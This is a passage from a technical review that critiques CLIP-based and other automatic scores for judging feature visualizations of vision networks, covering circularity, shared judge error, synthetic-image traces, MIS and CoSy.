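For the classification score in the table, CLIP assigned each picture to the ImageNet class whose name it matched best, averaging over 80 sentence templates. Neither VITAL nor MACO uses CLIP, so VITAL's score of 66.62 per cent, compared with 12.87 for MACO, is good evidence that VITAL's pictures are easier to recognize.

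The score doesn't show how faithful VITAL's pictures are to the unit, because it treats the class name as the correct description of the unit, as did the task in which people named the pictures. Generated pictures can also score higher than real photographs. For a large vision transformer, CLIP recognized 68.17 per cent of VITAL's pictures and 64.78 per cent of the photographs, probably because the pictures show the class in a more typical form.

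CLIP-IQA ignores the class. It compares an image with the texts "Good photo." and "Bad photo." and converts the two similarities into a probability:

p = exp(s_good/τ) / [exp(s_good/τ) + exp(s_bad/τ)]

*DEXTER* reports an average of 0.94 (standard deviation 0.03) for its own images and 0.89 (standard deviation 0.09) for DiffExplainer's. If τ has CLIP's usual value of 0.01, these averages correspond to differences between s_good and s_bad of about 0.028 and 0.021, so DEXTER's advantage is less than 0.01 in cosine similarity.

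The ranking of older methods also raises doubts. A 2016 method that optimizes pixels with hand-written penalties scored 0.82, while the generator of Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues scored 0.74, although its pictures look much more like photographs.

Carnemolla and colleagues add a version called Semantic CLIP-IQA, which uses "Good photo of a" and "Bad photo of a" followed by the class name. DEXTER scored 0.96 on it and DiffExplainer 0.90. The score is meant to measure whether an image fits its class, but it depends only on the difference between the two similarities:

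s_good − s_bad = u·(v_good − v_bad)

Both texts name the class, so most of the name's effect on the score cancels out. A sharp photograph of a cello could therefore score well as a "good photo of a lion".

### Scoring well by showing the prompt

Using CLIP as a judge is circular when CLIP similarity is already part of the objective. The search changes the image until the similarity is high, so a high score shows that the optimization worked. To count as evidence about the unit, the score would have to be more likely if the unit really responds to the content of the prompt:

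P(high score | unit responds to saltshakers) / P(high score | unit responds to something else)

With CLIP in the loss, this ratio is close to 1. A low score would be somewhat more informative, since it could mean that activating the unit and matching the prompt require different changes to the image.

Suppose someone uses CLIP-Illusion and the prompt "saltshaker" to visualize a dead unit, one whose activation is zero for every image. The loss −(D + ε)(a + γl) reduces to −(D + ε)γl, which still rewards the class score l and the CLIP similarity D. The result could be a beautiful saltshaker with perfect accuracy, the right CLIP classification and a high CLIP-IQA score, although the unit contributed nothing. Such units exist. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) found that in 89 of 835 vision models, more than 1 per cent of the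 units hardly changed their activation across ImageNet's training images.

The activation score would be low for a dead unit, but not for one that responds to any shiny grey surface. The same saltshaker would activate that unit strongly, and all five scores could be excellent even though a viewer would misidentify what the unit responds to.

Zhou and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a real network. Their method, EnergyDPS, generates images with a diffusion model and at each denoising step adds a push in the direction that raises a feature's activation a(x). It uses no text. In one experiment they added a second push towards a fixed prompt, with CLIP score f(x), so that the method aimed for images in proportion to

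p(x) · exp(β·a(x) + η·f(x))

where p(x) is the diffusion model's own distribution and β and η set the strength of the two pushes. Across four example images, the CLIP score rose from 4.2 to 40.8, while the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. The content changed completely. Anyone who ranked these images by CLIP score would prefer the last one, even though the feature responded to it no more strongly than to the first.

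### How much of CLIP is in the picture

The objection to judging images with CLIP is weaker when CLIP played a smaller part in making them. It applies fully to CLIP-Illusion and to direct inversions of CLIP. *NeuroInspect* avoids the problem by measuring activation instead.

DEXTER and DiffExplainer are an intermediate case. Neither includes CLIP similarity in its objective, but both use Stable Diffusion, which was trained to generate images from the embeddings of CLIP's text encoder. If the encoder confuses a space bar with a bar in outer space, the generator may draw the wrong one and the image may still score well with CLIP. This advantage partly cancels when comparing the two methods by CLIP-IQA, but not when comparing them with older methods that don't use CLIP. DEXTER may also score higher because it uses real words, which produce text embeddings like those the generator was trained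 on, whereas a soft prompt can lie far outside them. Its higher score would then reflect more ordinary input to the generator rather than a better account of the classifier. Scoring images that Stable Diffusion makes from the class name alone would test this, but *DEXTER* reports only classification results for such images.

VITAL and MACO do not use CLIP to guide their visualizations, so CLIP scores are an independent check on them. But VITAL's score depends heavily on its reference photographs, which already show the class.

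### Judges from other model families

One reply to the circularity argument is to use a different judge. Zhou and colleagues showed pictures of 100 random features to four people and two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, and had them rate from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of pictures conveyed a shared meaning. EnergyDPS got the highest average from the people and from both models. MACO and DiffExplainer got almost equal averages from the people (1.92 and 1.95) and from GPT-5.4 (2.09 and 2.14), but Gemini rated MACO clearly higher (2.57 against 1.90). Using a second judge can therefore show that a ranking depends on the first, but clarity ratings from any judge don't measure how faithful the pictures are to the features.

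Colin and colleagues tested their text scores more thoroughly. They first rated the plausibility of people's descriptions with CLIP, then rescored all 4,470 with six other encoders, including larger and open-source versions of CLIP, two SigLIP models and BLIP, which has a different design. The rank correlations with the original scores ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 in their table, slightly below the range given in the main text. Among the five networks of the same size, the one trained on labelled images came first with every encoder and SigLIP came last, even when SigLIP did the scoring.

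CLIP was also one of the networks under study. Every CLIP and SigLIP encoder scored descriptions of CLIP's features at least as high as those of the two DINO models, but BLIP scored them much lower (0.316, compared with 0.372 and 0.370). This is only a hint that related encoders favor the same descriptions, because just one encoder gave a different result.

Agreement between judges can't settle whether they are right. Suppose that each judge's score is the sum of three independent parts: the true quality T, an error C that all judges share, and an individual error E. The correlation between two judges is then

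(Var T + Var C) / (Var T + Var C + Var E)

A correlation of 0.9 between judges could mean that 90 per cent of the variation in their scores is true quality, or that 50 per cent is true quality and 40 per cent is shared error. Adding more judges averages out their independent errors but leaves the shared error unchanged.

Shared training data probably explains the similar gender biases in CLIP-type encoders, and it is also a likely source of C. Even if a judge was trained without captions, most of the dog sleds in its training images will have been on snow. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that an external judge has its own biases, and they used the same judge for all networks so that its biases would affect each network equally. This works less well for comparing guided pictures with unguided ones, because a judge that shares the guide's associations favours the guided ones.

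A judge doesn't have to be independent in every respect, though. If CLIP may have misread "wooden spoon" and added a table, a classifier trained on labelled photographs is a useful check because it has no text encoder that could make the same mistake.

### Traces of how an image was made

CLIP may also react to signs that an image is synthetic. Asperti embedded human-made and AI-generated paintings together and computed the directions in which the embeddings vary most. The two groups largely separated along these directions, although the calculation didn't use the labels. The separation appeared across several collections, image generators and versions of CLIP, and persisted after the images were converted to greyscale, cropped or greatly reduced in resolution. Simple image statistics explained little of the separation, and measurements of texture at several scales explained more, but only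 part of it.

This makes it risky to compare CLIP scores for photographs, images from diffusion models and images made by optimizing pixels. Each process leaves its own texture, and part of a difference in score may come from texture that people barely notice. The study's directions are specific to the collections of paintings it used, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be for feature visualizations. But Asperti's near-invisible changes to paintings moved their embeddings considerably. DEXTER's CLIP-IQA advantage corresponds to a difference in cosine of less than 0.01, so even a small effect of this kind could matter there.

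### Replacing the participants with an image similarity model

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel avoid language altogether. Their Machine Interpretability Score automates the prediction test of Borowski and colleagues, with strongly exciting references (E⁺) and weakly exciting ones (E⁻). The software computes the average similarity s(q, E) between each new image q and each set of references. If q⁺ is the correct choice and q⁻ the other image, the probability of choosing correctly is

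p = σ( { [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)] } / α )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The score is the average of p over 20 such trials. The paper gives α as 0.16 and writes it as a multiplier. In that form the score could never exceed about 0.66, yet it reaches 0.99 for some units, so the software presumably divides by α.

With photographs as references, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human results for individual units, where noise in the human data limits any measure to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest units in each of two networks, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predicted differences. With feature visualizations as references, the rank correlation was 0.88, but this was between averages for whole networks, so it doesn't show whether the score can judge pictures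 of a single unit.

The measure isn't fully independent of CLIP either. It computes similarity with DreamSim, which combines several vision models, some trained in the same way as CLIP, and adjusts them to match human judgements. Replacing DreamSim with DISTS, an older measure based on a network trained only on ImageNet, lowered the correlation for individual units from 0.80 to 0.70. DISTS may still be the better choice for CLIP-guided pictures, because it doesn't depend on CLIP.

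The formula also rewards the kind of elimination that Colin and colleagues found in people, because a new image scores lower if it resembles the weakly exciting references. Dropping E⁻ from the formula would remove this shortcut. The control with pictures made from the same prompt without the unit would also be easy to add.

Zimmermann and colleagues hope that researchers will optimize networks for interpretability once they can measure it at scale. But if someone optimized visualizations for the score, a high score would again show little more than that the search had succeeded.

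*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes other automatic measures, which rate how clear, similar or polysemantic a unit's example images look. These measures often did better than the participants in user studies. But they assess only the example images, so a clear set of misleading images would still score well.

### Testing a description on the unit itself

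*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) uses a unit's own activations to test a description of it in words, such as "polka dots". A text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), generates a set of images from the description. The target network then processes these images and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the software compares the unit's activations on the two sets.

One measure, AUC, is the share of all pairs in which the synthetic image b excites the unit more than the control photograph a:

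AUC = (number of pairs with a < b) / (number of all pairs)

A value of 0.5 is chance level. The other measure, the mean activation difference, divides the gap between the two average activations by the standard deviation of the control activations. It reflects how much more strongly the unit responds, but it is more sensitive to outliers.

Kopf and colleagues checked the procedure on class outputs, whose correct descriptions are known. For a ResNet-18, correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.47 for random names. The networks responded slightly more strongly to synthetic images of a class than to real ones, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same procedure to evaluate *LINE* in 2026.

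The control set determines how hard the test is. CoSy's controls are photographs of many different subjects, so even a roughly correct description can easily score well. The activation comparison for VITAL at the start of this section adapts CoSy but uses the 50 photographs that activate the neuron most as controls, so its AUC of 0.56 isn't comparable with CoSy's 0.98. It also scores the optimized pictures directly, so it measures how strongly they activate the neuron, not how well a description fits it.

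To test a guided visualization properly, someone would first describe the picture without seeing the prompt. CoSy would then generate new images from that description. Neither noise in the original picture nor a high CLIP similarity could raise the score, because only the unit's response to the new images counts. The class name used as the prompt should go through the same test. If "saltshaker" scores as well as the description, the picture has added nothing that CoSy can detect.

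What the generator usually draws can still produce a false success. SDXL, which encodes prompts with two CLIP-type text encoders, will usually draw a saltshaker with holes in its lid, so the description "saltshaker" would score well for a unit that responds to round holes. Changing one part of the description at a time would help. For this unit, "a saltshaker with a smooth lid" should score low, and "a metal sheet with round holes" should score high. Fine details are harder to test this way. If a visualization correctly showed that a unit responds to a certain curl of a petal, but nobody could describe the curl well enough for SDXL to draw it, CoSy would give the visualization a low score.
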